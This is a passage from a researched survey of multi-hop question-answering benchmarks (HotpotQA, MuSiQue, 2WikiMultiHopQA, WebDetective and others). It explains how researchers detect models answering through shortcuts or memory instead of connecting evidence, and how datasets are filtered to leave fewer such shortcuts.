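| New names and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| False chains added | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The new names and rewritten evidence lowered the models' accuracy by only two points but more than doubled their dependence on the evidence. Memory therefore probably explains much of their success on the original questions after a deletion. The rewriting also split some facts across several sentences, so the increase doesn't measure memory alone. The further increase from the false chains suggests that shortcuts remained after the renaming. With only one chain in the context, a model could often find the right answer despite a missing link, but not when it had several complete chains to choose from.

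These results for the rebuilt questions don't measure how much of a model's score on the original MuSiQue comes from connecting paragraphs, because the model can use its memory at any step of the original questions.

#### Asking whether the text supports a claim

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the DiRe probe to fact-checking models, which judge whether a document supports a claim. They took claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence and deleted sentences so that the remaining evidence was insufficient. A model gets credit only if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it after the deletion.

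This task largely avoids the problem of known facts, because a model that knows the claim is true should still reject it when the document no longer supports it. After the deletion, models changed their verdict on 18% to 54% of the claims they had accepted with the full document. So for most of the models, more than half of the correct verdicts did not depend on the complete evidence.

The highest figure, 54%, is misleading, however. It belongs to a version of FactCG, the researchers' own system, which passed the whole test on 24.4% of the claims. MiniCheck, a rival with the same underlying language model, also passed on 24.4% but had a figure of only 34%. Dividing the pass rate by these figures shows that FactCG accepted about 45% of the supported claims and MiniCheck about 71%. FactCG was more cautious, but no better at telling complete evidence from incomplete. With DeBERTa as the underlying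 model instead, FactCG passed more often than MiniCheck (33.9% against 26.5%).

#### Looking beyond the answer

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, gave four small language models the unanswerable versions of MuSiQue questions, which lack necessary evidence. Each model repeated its correct answer on between 18% and 22% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full context. They don't determine whether these answers came from memory or shortcuts, and they caution that annotated evidence "marks support, not necessity".

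They also tested whether a model registers a missing sentence even when its answer stays the same. Before a model writes the first word of its answer, it gives every word or word piece in its vocabulary a log-probability. Lei and Liu subtract the average from these values to get a vector *v* for the original context and *v*′ for the shortened one. The change is

1 − (*v* · *v*′) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v*′‖),

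which is zero if the pattern of preferences stays the same. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, they deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, another sentence of equal length from the same paragraph. In cases where neither deletion changed the answer, losing the supporting sentence caused the larger change 82.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. The probability of the original answer was a much poorer guide. It fell further for the supporting sentence in only 53.9% of cases.

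A model may therefore have used the deleted text even if its answer stays the same after the deletion, so a DiRe score doesn't show that the model ignored that text. But the shift in preferences doesn't show that the model was connecting facts either, since a sentence on the question's topic could affect its predictions without being part of any chain of reasoning.

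## Asking the sub-questions

Another way to test how a model reaches its answers is to keep the paragraphs the same and change the question. A model that answers a two-hop question by taking both hops should also be able to answer each hop as a separate sub-question. If it can't, it may have answered the whole question in some other way.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, ran this test on HotpotQA. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The model correctly answered 1999. But when asked which film has Schwarzenegger in that role, it answered *True Lies*, the subject of a distractor paragraph, instead of *End of Days*. When asked in what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days*, it answered 1999 again. Tang and colleagues suggest that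 the model found the year by matching the band's name with the text around the answer, which doesn't require knowing the film.

### Splitting 1,000 questions in two

They used only bridge questions and made the sub-questions in four steps.

1. A neural network predicts where to split the question, and hand-written rules turn the pieces into two sub-questions. The second has a blank for the bridge entity. The network comes from DecompRC, a 2019 system that answers questions by splitting them up, and had learned from 400 annotated examples.
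2. A program finds the bridge entity, which answers the first sub-question. It checks whether the title of one supporting paragraph appears in the other. If both titles do, it picks the one that is in neither the question nor the answer.
3. The program fills the blank with the bridge entity. The second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question.
4. An annotator corrects any errors and discards questions that don't need multi-hop reasoning.

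The annotators saw only the two supporting paragraphs, so they couldn't notice when weak distractors made a question easy. The 1,000 questions they approved may therefore include many like the bonobo question.

The test covered three systems from 2019: DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA (Cognitive Graph). The table shows the percentage of questions with each combination of right and wrong answers, scored by exact match.

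| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
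| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, but on 35.1% of all whole questions it did so while failing at least one sub-question. It therefore failed at least one sub-question on 60.4% (35.1/58.1) of the whole questions it answered correctly. The same rate is 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

Strict marking explains part of this, since "1986 to 2013" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues therefore also accepted answers with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one answer contained the other. This lowered the failure rates to 48.9% for DFGN, 38.4% for DecompRC and 38.9% for CogQA.

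### Skipped hops or unfamiliar wording?

The most common failure was a wrong answer to the first sub-question only, as one would expect from a model that skips the first hop. Finding the bridge entity also seems to have made little difference to whether a model got the whole question right. Under the lenient marking, DFGN correctly answered the first sub-question for 68% of the whole questions it got right and 56% of those it got wrong. The figures were 73% and 66% for DecompRC, and 70% and 60% for CogQA. If the models had needed the bridge entity, these gaps should have been much larger.

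But skipping the first hop can't explain failures on the second sub-question. That sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question, so it should be easier whether or not the model takes a shortcut. The table shows how often each model failed each sub-question after answering the whole question correctly, again using the lenient marking.

| Sub-question failed | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
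|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32% | 27% | 30% |
| Second | 26% | 16% | 14% |

The models were trained on long, two-part questions, so the shorter wording of the sub-questions may have made them harder for the models to answer. If so, it probably caused some failures on both sub-questions. DFGN failed the two sub-questions almost equally often, so its results are weak evidence of skipped hops. The evidence is stronger for DecompRC and CogQA.

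A model that answers both sub-questions may still use a shortcut on the whole question. For example, it may be able to find the film but answer 1999 without doing so.

### Inverted comparisons

In their 2023 study, Ho and colleagues applied a similar test to the BigBird models they had trained in four ways. They replaced each bridge question in the 2WikiMultiHopQA development set with one of its sub-questions. They also inverted the comparison questions without changing the facts needed to answer them, so that "Who was born first?" became "Who was born later?"

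| Training | EM, original questions | EM, altered questions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 72.03 | 37.09 | 48.5% |
| Answers and sentences | 72.82 | 34.26 | 53.0% |
| Answers and relations | 72.33 | 32.67 | 54.8% |
| All three | 73.60 | 34.19 | 53.6% |

All four models lost about half of their score, and training on the intermediate tasks didn't help. Learning relations had reduced the effect of position bias the most, but here it led to the largest fall.

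The results on HotpotQA-small were less clear. On 659 automatically altered questions, the four scores fell by 22% to 26%. On the 134 that crowd workers had checked, the answer-only model's score fell by 29.5% and that of the model with all three tasks by 42.8%. But the two models' scores on those questions differed by only eight correct answers.

Ho and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the extra training did not help:

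- The relation task has a different form from the test. The model learned to label pairs of entities, not to answer questions about them.
- The relations are incomplete for comparison questions. They include both birth dates, for example, but not the step of comparing them.
- The model ignores the order of the relations, so it doesn't learn which hop comes first.

Their counts confirm that the model's relation predictions and answers were poorly connected. The model trained on answers and relations answered 32.8% of the altered questions correctly when it had predicted the relations correctly, and 32.5% when it had not. For the model trained on all three tasks, the figures were 37.5% and 30.7%.

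Their examples of errors suggest another reason. When asked who directed the film *Polish-Russian War*, the model named Andrzej Żuławski, the father of the director, Xawery Żuławski. When asked for the spouse of Francesca von Habsburg, it named her mother-in-law. In both cases it predicted the correct relation but went one hop too far. Since 2WikiMultiHopQA has no single-hop questions, the model may have learned to always take another hop. Two examples can't show how common this is, but a model that does this fails the sub-question without having skipped any hop in the original question.

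Inverted comparisons avoid this problem because they need as many hops as the originals. They also have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. A model that ignores the inversion will miss nearly every question whose original version it answered correctly. In one example, the model correctly placed one airport in Canada and another in the United States, then answered "no" when asked whether they were in different countries. But Ho and colleagues report a single score for sub-questions and inverted comparisons together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall.

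Language models can be inconsistent about simple relations too. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations among 11 to 51 objects and found that none was fully consistent, although larger reasoning models did better.

### The same sub-questions with language models

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, on the HotpotQA sub-questions from 2020. They first discarded every question that their models could answer with a supporting document missing, then supplied only the supporting documents. In English, Gemma got at least one sub-question wrong for about 12% of the multi-hop questions it answered correctly. The rates for the 2019 systems were far higher, but those systems were tested with distractors and on unfiltered questions, so the figures aren't comparable.

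The filter should have removed most questions with shortcuts, so something else probably caused many of the remaining failures. Meng and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell when they removed parts of each document. The first-hop document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. In most cases its share was higher when Gemma had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly, so Gemma was apparently using a document that it couldn't answer a direct question about.

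They also translated the questions and documents. When everything was in English, Gemma failed only the first sub-question in 7% of its correct answers. With Chinese questions and at least one document in another language, that share rose to 33%. The questions asked for the same facts, so the increase must come mainly from the languages or the translations. A failed sub-question can therefore mean the model had trouble understanding it.

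Models also fail in the opposite way, answering both sub-questions correctly but not the whole question. This accounted for 14% of Gemma's wrong answers in English and 8% to 12% of the 2019 systems' wrong answers.

Marking answers remains a problem with newer models. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models MuSiQue's sub-questions along with the paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an answer F1 of 69.7, the older Llama-3.1-70B reached 62.5, and GPT-5 reached only 46.8. Yet GPT-5 identified the supporting paragraphs better than Llama did (85.3 against 81.3), so it may often have found the right answer but worded it differently from the reference.

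### Counting hops in written answers

When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can check the steps without asking separate questions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* defines a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document. Annotators compare the number of hops in the model's answer, *N*<sub>model</sub>, with the number required, *N*<sub>gold</sub>.

An early version of the scheme had a "short-cut" class for correct answers that had no wrong hops but fewer hops than the gold reasoning (*N*<sub>model</sub> < *N*<sub>gold</sub>). The final version puts all answers whose hops are correct but too few in one class and records separately whether the final answer is right. Other classes cover wrong hops, unnecessary hops and misread questions.

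The annotators labelled 1,080 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Most correct answers had the right number of hops and no errors. The most common fault was taking too many hops, and correct answers with too few were uncommon. Claude sometimes skipped a hop on comparison questions and still answered correctly. This isn't always a fault, because one document can be enough to answer a comparison question, as in the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC.

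Questions with more hops were much harder for the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote a fully correct chain for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions.

This kind of annotation takes about four minutes per answer on MuSiQue. GPT-4.1 mini was about 20 times faster. Its agreement with the human labels was between 74% and 93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on which model wrote the answers, but between 47% and 78% on MuSiQue, which is too low to replace human annotators.

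### Four-hop questions with annotated steps

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers. The questions extend two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata, and each includes at least one calculation. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting them.

One question asks about a political party in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The steps are:

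1. The author is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country is Ireland.
3. The number of committees is C(7, 3) = 35.
4. The Irish party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

The models answer from memory and choose from four options. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on the whole question and on the last step alone, when they are given the answers to the earlier steps.

| Model | Whole, direct answer | Whole, written steps | Last step, direct answer | Last step, written steps |
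|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 78.4 |

On the first three steps, the same models scored 85% to 91% when answering directly and 92% to 96% with written steps.

Gu and colleagues then grouped the questions by how many of the four sub-questions a model had failed. When a model had answered all four correctly, its average accuracy on the whole question was still only about 60% when it answered directly. Writing out the steps raised that accuracy by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference when the model had failed three of the sub-questions.

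If models often used shortcuts, they should answer more whole questions than their success on the steps would allow. Suppose GPT-5.4's chances of success on the four steps are independent. When answering directly, it would then get all four right for

0.856 × 0.870 × 0.848 × 0.661 ≈ 42%

of the questions. Guessing among four options on the rest would raise its score to about 56%, but it actually scored 49%. The estimate is rough, because some correct steps were guesses and success on one step may make success on another more likely. Still, it gives no sign that GPT-5.4 relied on shortcuts.

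When the models had to write the answer instead of choosing an option, GPT-5.4 reached only 27.1 EM with written steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's EM fell from 20.7 to 14.8 when it wrote out its steps, although its multiple-choice score rose. Gu and colleagues found that Claude's final answer was often buried in long text, so the scoring program missed it.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

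Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, checked 2,598 written answers from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They first discarded 434 of 1,300 questions, most of them from MuSiQue, because of problems such as missing evidence or unclear wording. For each answer, annotators judged whether every step followed from the evidence, whether the steps addressed the question, and whether they led to the answer given.

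The final answer was correct in 81.4% of responses, but only 73.7% met all three conditions, so at least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers (9.5%) came with faulty reasoning. In these cases, a model could have used a shortcut, or it could have reasoned properly but explained its reasoning badly.

In another 87 cases, the written steps led to the correct answer, but the model gave a different one. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It wrote that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, then answered "Please Give".

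Even a complete and correct set of steps doesn't show that the model used them to reach its answer. Chu and colleagues had annotators judge whether the written reasoning was valid, and they distinguish this from whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the steps as part of a model's output, not as a record of its hidden reasoning.

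## Building datasets that leave fewer shortcuts

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each question as a whole, which made the hops hard to test separately. Trivedi and colleagues instead built MuSiQue by joining single-hop questions from existing datasets into questions with two to four hops, and they tested each join before keeping it.

The two-hop question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" can be built from two single-hop questions: "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Because the two parts exist separately, a program can mask Nujoma's name in the second question and check whether a model still answers "Pohamba". If it does, the first hop is unnecessary.

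### When a shortcut pays better than reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues use probability to explain the problem. Suppose a model answers each step of a question correctly with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, it gets all *k* of them right with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that goes straight to the last step, without the earlier answers, succeeds with probability *r*, however many steps it skips.

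Here is an example with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6.

| Hops | All steps | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% |

Full reasoning does slightly better than the shortcut on two-hop questions, but on three-hop questions it succeeds only 51% of the time, so training favours the shortcut. To prevent this, a dataset has to keep the shortcut's success rate, *r*, below the success rate of full reasoning over *k* hops, *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls with every added hop.

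The results on MuSiQue fit this argument fairly well. A 2021 model that splits each question into steps and answers them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If 57.9% is *p*², the formula predicts about 44 for three hops and 34 for four. Another model, which answers directly from all the paragraphs, scored about 42 F1 at every number of hops. A last-step shortcut would produce this flat pattern, although the last steps of longer questions might also be easier.

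### The condition and the filters

A MuSiQue question consists of steps *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>n</sub> with answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>. There is a link from *q*<sub>j</sub> to *q*<sub>i</sub> if *q*<sub>i</sub> mentions the answer *a*<sub>j</sub>. Let *C* be the paragraphs, *M* a strong question-answering model, and *q*<sub>i∖j</sub> the step *q*<sub>i</sub> with *a*<sub>j</sub> masked. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if

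- *M*(*q*<sub>i∖j</sub>; *C*) ≠ *a*<sub>i</sub> for every link, and
- *M*(*q*<sub>i</sub>; ∅) ≠ *a*<sub>i</sub> for every step, where ∅ means that *M* gets no paragraphs.

In the example, *M* must be unable to answer "Who succeeded ___?" even when given the paragraphs, and unable to answer "Who was the first President of Namibia?" without them. HotpotQA's question about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel violates the first rule.

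Trivedi and colleagues applied the condition in five steps.

1. They collected single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. They dropped any question that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since it was probably faulty.
2. They paired two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity mentioned in the second, the second answer did not occur in the first question, and the supporting paragraphs were different. Three automatic checks had to agree that both mentions meant the same entity. Crowd workers later rejected 8% of the pairs.
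3. Two Longformer models answered each first question without any text. The question passed if their average F1 was below 0.5.
4. Two Longformer models answered each second question with the linking entity masked, using the supporting paragraph and nine distractors. The question passed if their average answer F1 was at most 0.25. It also passed with an answer F1 of up to 0.75 if the models did not both identify the supporting paragraph perfectly.
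5. The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops. Seventeen crowd workers, whom they had selected from 100 in a trial round, then wrote each one as a natural question.

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, against 74.5% of the first questions.

The researchers chose the F1 thresholds by reading some predictions at various scores and judging when an answer meant the same as the reference. For example, "President Barack Obama" scores 0.8 against "Barack Obama", so a threshold of 0.75 would reject a question if the models' answers were that close to the reference. They acknowledge that stricter thresholds would leave fewer shortcuts but also a smaller dataset. The word-overlap detector's threshold of 0.65 is also a judgment call.

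Averaging two models also makes the filter for second questions more lenient than it looks. If one model answers the masked question perfectly and the other gets it completely wrong, the average is 0.5, which would fail a first question. A second question with that average passes as long as either model picked a wrong paragraph, which the model with the wrong answer probably did.

Another gap is that models can still answer some questions from memory. The researchers applied the no-text test only to the first question in each pair. In a longer chain, every step except the last is the first question of some pair, so only the last step goes untested. A model that has memorized who succeeded Sam Nujoma can answer that question without the paragraph, as long as it has identified Nujoma as the person in question.

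### Distractors and the training split

Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, Trivedi and colleagues deleted the intermediate answers from all its single-hop questions and searched with the remaining text. This addresses the weakness in the bonobo question, where the distractors made only the first hop harder. A query that also contains "Who succeeded ___?" can return paragraphs about other successions, which contain competing answers to the second hop.

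The distractors also come from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions. Supporting paragraphs can differ in style or content from ordinary Wikipedia text, so a model could learn to recognise them without reading the question. That clue disappears if every distractor is a supporting paragraph for another question.

Building questions from reusable parts creates its own shortcut. MuSiQue's 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different final answers, an average of six questions per answer. With a random split, the same sub-question could appear in both the training and test sets. MuSiQue therefore allows no overlap in sub-questions, their answers, or supporting paragraphs between the training set and the development and test sets. This left 19,938 questions for training, 2,417 for development and 2,459 for testing.

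To measure what these steps contributed, they built versions of the dataset without them. The table gives F1 scores for a model that reads one paragraph, a model that gets the paragraphs but not the question, and a model that reads the question and all the paragraphs.

| Version | One paragraph | Paragraphs, no question | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the filters for first and second questions | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
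| With a random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

How the data is split into training and test sets matters most. With a random split, a model without access to the question scored 69.5 F1, presumably because it had learned which answers go with which paragraphs. WikiHop had a similar problem with its article about London.

The filters lowered the scores and also increased a model's gain from reading all the paragraphs instead of one, from 1.4 points to 10.3. The comparison is slightly uneven because a language model wrote the unfiltered questions and people wrote the filtered ones.

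Trivedi and colleagues also conclude that 20 paragraphs leave fewer shortcuts than 10, but their figures support this only in part. With distractors from the special pool, doubling the number of paragraphs lowered the score of the model that reads everything from 54.1 to 42.3, but raised the single-paragraph model's score from 28.0 to 32.0. The longer context made the task harder mainly for the model that could connect paragraphs.

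### Comparison with the older datasets

The researchers then trained the same kinds of models on about 20,000 questions from each of three datasets. All scores are answer F1, and the models date from 2021 or earlier.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
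| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The single-paragraph model scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on either HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA. People scored only five or six points lower, so faulty questions can't explain most of the model's drop. The best model trailed people by 28 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

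The model that was not shown the question could also identify supporting paragraphs in the older datasets, with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It scored zero on MuSiQue, but 66.4 when the researchers took MuSiQue's distractors from all of Wikipedia instead of the special pool, so the pool explains the zero score.

The DiRe scores estimate how well a model can do with disconnected reasoning. They equal 92% of the same model's ordinary score on HotpotQA (74.9), and 80% on both 2WikiMultiHopQA (79.5) and MuSiQue (47.3). These percentages are rough, because a model may pass the DiRe probe on questions it misses in the ordinary test. But they suggest that most of the model's score on MuSiQue still didn't require connecting the paragraphs. MuSiQue reduced what the model could score through shortcuts, but also what it scored through proper reasoning.

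Trivedi and colleagues checked for remaining shortcuts by rerunning their filters on the finished development set, using models trained on the finished training set. 79.0% of the second questions and 87.7% of the first questions passed, so about a fifth of the second questions failed a test they had passed during construction. The true share with shortcuts could be higher, because models trained on filtered questions have had less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

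### Unanswerable twins

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, also pairs each question with a context that lacks the information needed to answer it. To build this context, Trivedi and colleagues choose one reasoning step at random and make sure its answer appears nowhere in the text. This is stricter than their sufficiency test on HotpotQA, which removed only the annotated paragraph and could leave the same information in another one. As in that test, a model gets credit for its answer only if it correctly labels both contexts as sufficient or insufficient.

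On the test set, the best model's answer score fell from 52.3 to 34.8 under this rule, and the single-paragraph model's fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Random labeling would get both twins right a quarter of the time, which would leave the single-paragraph model with about 9 points. Its score of 2.3 suggests that it usually gave both twins the same label, as expected if it can't detect a missing step.

The labels are not perfect. One of the researchers judged 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the label in 45, or 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%.

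### Scores on MuSiQue in 2026

In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that searches the supplied paragraphs for up to 20 turns. ReAct is a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. SLEUTH, Liu's method, also makes the model keep a list of confirmed facts, possible answers and open questions. The scores measure exact match.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue, 2 hops | MuSiQue, 3 hops | MuSiQue, 4 hops |
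|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60.2 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| SLEUTH | 66.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 |

Weighted by the number of questions, these scores average 51.7 for ReAct and 63.4 for SLEUTH across MuSiQue. Two-hop MuSiQue questions were no harder for SLEUTH than HotpotQA questions, although the best models of 2021 had scored 25 F1 points lower on MuSiQue overall than on HotpotQA.

Accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of hops grew than the probability argument predicts. If ReAct's 54.6% on two-hop questions is *p*², it should get about 40% on three-hop questions and 30% on four-hop questions, but it got 52% and 42%. Shortcuts or memory could explain this. So could exact match, which rejects some correct answers for their wording regardless of the number of hops. ReAct also ran out of turns on 17.8% of the four-hop questions, so some of its errors were not reasoning errors.

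An answer's wording can greatly affect its exact-match (EM) score. *MARCH* (2025) reports that ReAct averaged 56.8 F1 but only 14.0 EM across three language models on MuSiQue. SLEUTH's instructions tell the model to copy answers verbatim from the text, which probably explains part of its lead over ReAct.

Researchers can also use MuSiQue's annotated steps to test whether a model can plan a solution. Liu and colleagues asked models to break each question into steps and show which steps depend on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 92% of the annotated links on two-hop questions and 81% on four-hop questions, while Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% and 34%. When the models were given the steps and only had to link them, Llama replaced a necessary link with a direct shortcut on about 19% of questions, compared with 3% for Qwen3-32B. These errors are in the written plans and may not reflect how the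 models reach their answers.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used the same annotations to make training data. Small Qwen3.5 models answered the sub-questions in order, and the last answer became the training label for the whole question. In the first round, 45% of the labels from the 2-billion-parameter model were correct, and 65% of those from the 9-billion-parameter model. Training on these labels improved accuracy on whole questions, while training on the models' direct answers made little difference. This fits the filters' aim of making step-by-step answers more reliable than direct ones.

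### Latent reasoning without memorised links

MuSiQue's filters target shortcuts in the supplied text. A language model answering from memory can also skip a hop by linking the first entity directly to the answer. Researchers examine this shortcut when they study latent multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines facts without writing down the intermediate step.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found signs that models internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence on average that the models then used him to find the mother. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, followed this with a dataset called SOCRATES. (Sohee Yang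 led both studies and was not involved in HotpotQA.)

One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should recall 1984, then the United States. But it might reach the same answer through either of two shortcuts that SOCRATES excludes, associating Johansson with the United States or giving the most common answer to questions that ask for a country.

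- To exclude direct associations, Yang and colleagues removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. This cut about 100,000 candidates to 7,232 questions.
- To exclude guesses, they asked each model the question again with the first entity removed, as in "In the year the person was born...". If the model still gave the correct answer, they dropped the question for that model.

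They then measured how often a model answered the two-hop question correctly when it knew both facts. Of the 41 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its steps.

The overall figures mostly reflect questions whose bridge entity is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES. GPT-4o scored only 5.7% on these. It scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but there are only 166 such questions, mostly about national anthems and country codes. The scores are also probably somewhat too low, because the guessing rule removes only correct answers, including any that a model reached by reasoning but that match its default guess.

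For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a similar set of questions without these precautions, and the models scored about three times as high on it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* cites this threefold difference as evidence of factual shortcuts, and adds that models bypass the bridge entity entirely on questions prone to shortcuts. The experiment on internal representations gives weaker support for the second claim, because it compared country questions with year questions in a single model, Mistral 7B.

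The strongest evidence that models can reason latently comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its complete training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model learned both facts in 110 cases. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of them, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned the separate facts first.

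### Questions that do not describe the path

Multi-hop questions usually state which hops to take. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) gives the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Other benchmarks describe the answer by its attributes, for example as a former footballer who presents a radio programme and is at least 20 years older than his wife. A system can then search for someone who fits the description.

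The 200 questions in WebDetective, that paper's benchmark, exclude both kinds of hint. Its version of the question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" Using a controlled copy of Wikipedia, the system has to find that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

1. They started with a question that one Wikipedia page could answer and removed the direct link to the answer.
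2. They found the shortest remaining path of links between the two pages.
3. They kept the question only if Qwen3-235B, a large language model, failed without evidence, succeeded with the whole path, and failed again whenever one piece was missing.
4. People checked the reasoning and the wording.

The researchers also masked each entity on the path so that a system can find it only on the preceding page. This is meant to prevent shortcuts through pages that mention both the subject and the answer. But the masking may be incomplete, because in one of the paper's examples a system could find the right compilation album on the band's discography page instead of the single's page.

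The table shows some of the results for 25 models from 2025. "Had the evidence" means a model had found or could recall every necessary fact.

| Model | Had the evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 20.0% |

Finding the evidence was therefore only part of the difficulty. Inferring Kane Cornes's father from his brother's father is also uncertain, because the two could be half-brothers. And a model that learned who Kane's father is during training can answer without any hops. The researchers checked for this with Qwen3-235B when building the dataset, but another model may have learned different facts.

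### Hard for every model, or only for the filter's family?

A filter removes questions that one particular model can answer by a shortcut, so it may miss shortcuts that other kinds of model use. Trivedi and colleagues raised this concern about MuSiQue because its filter used Longformer, which is a transformer, like BERT and nearly all current language models. They therefore also tested a model based on the 2018 HotpotQA baseline, a recurrent network that processes words in order.

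The recurrent network scored 13.6 F1 on MuSiQue, against 51.0 on HotpotQA and 52.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its drop of 37 points from HotpotQA was larger than the 31 points that a Longformer model lost, which is evidence that MuSiQue's filter does not make questions harder only for transformers. But the recurrent network was a weak model and may have failed because MuSiQue has twice as many paragraphs. A strong non-transformer model would have been a better test.

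On WebDetective, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored only 21.5%, far below GPT-5. The filter may not explain this low score, because o4-mini (21.0%), DeepSeek-R1 (20.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (17.5%) did no better, and none of them belongs to the Qwen family. The filter also partly favoured Qwen, because it kept only questions that Qwen could answer when given the whole path. Researchers could separate these effects by filtering the same candidate questions twice, using a different model family each time, and testing both families on both sets.

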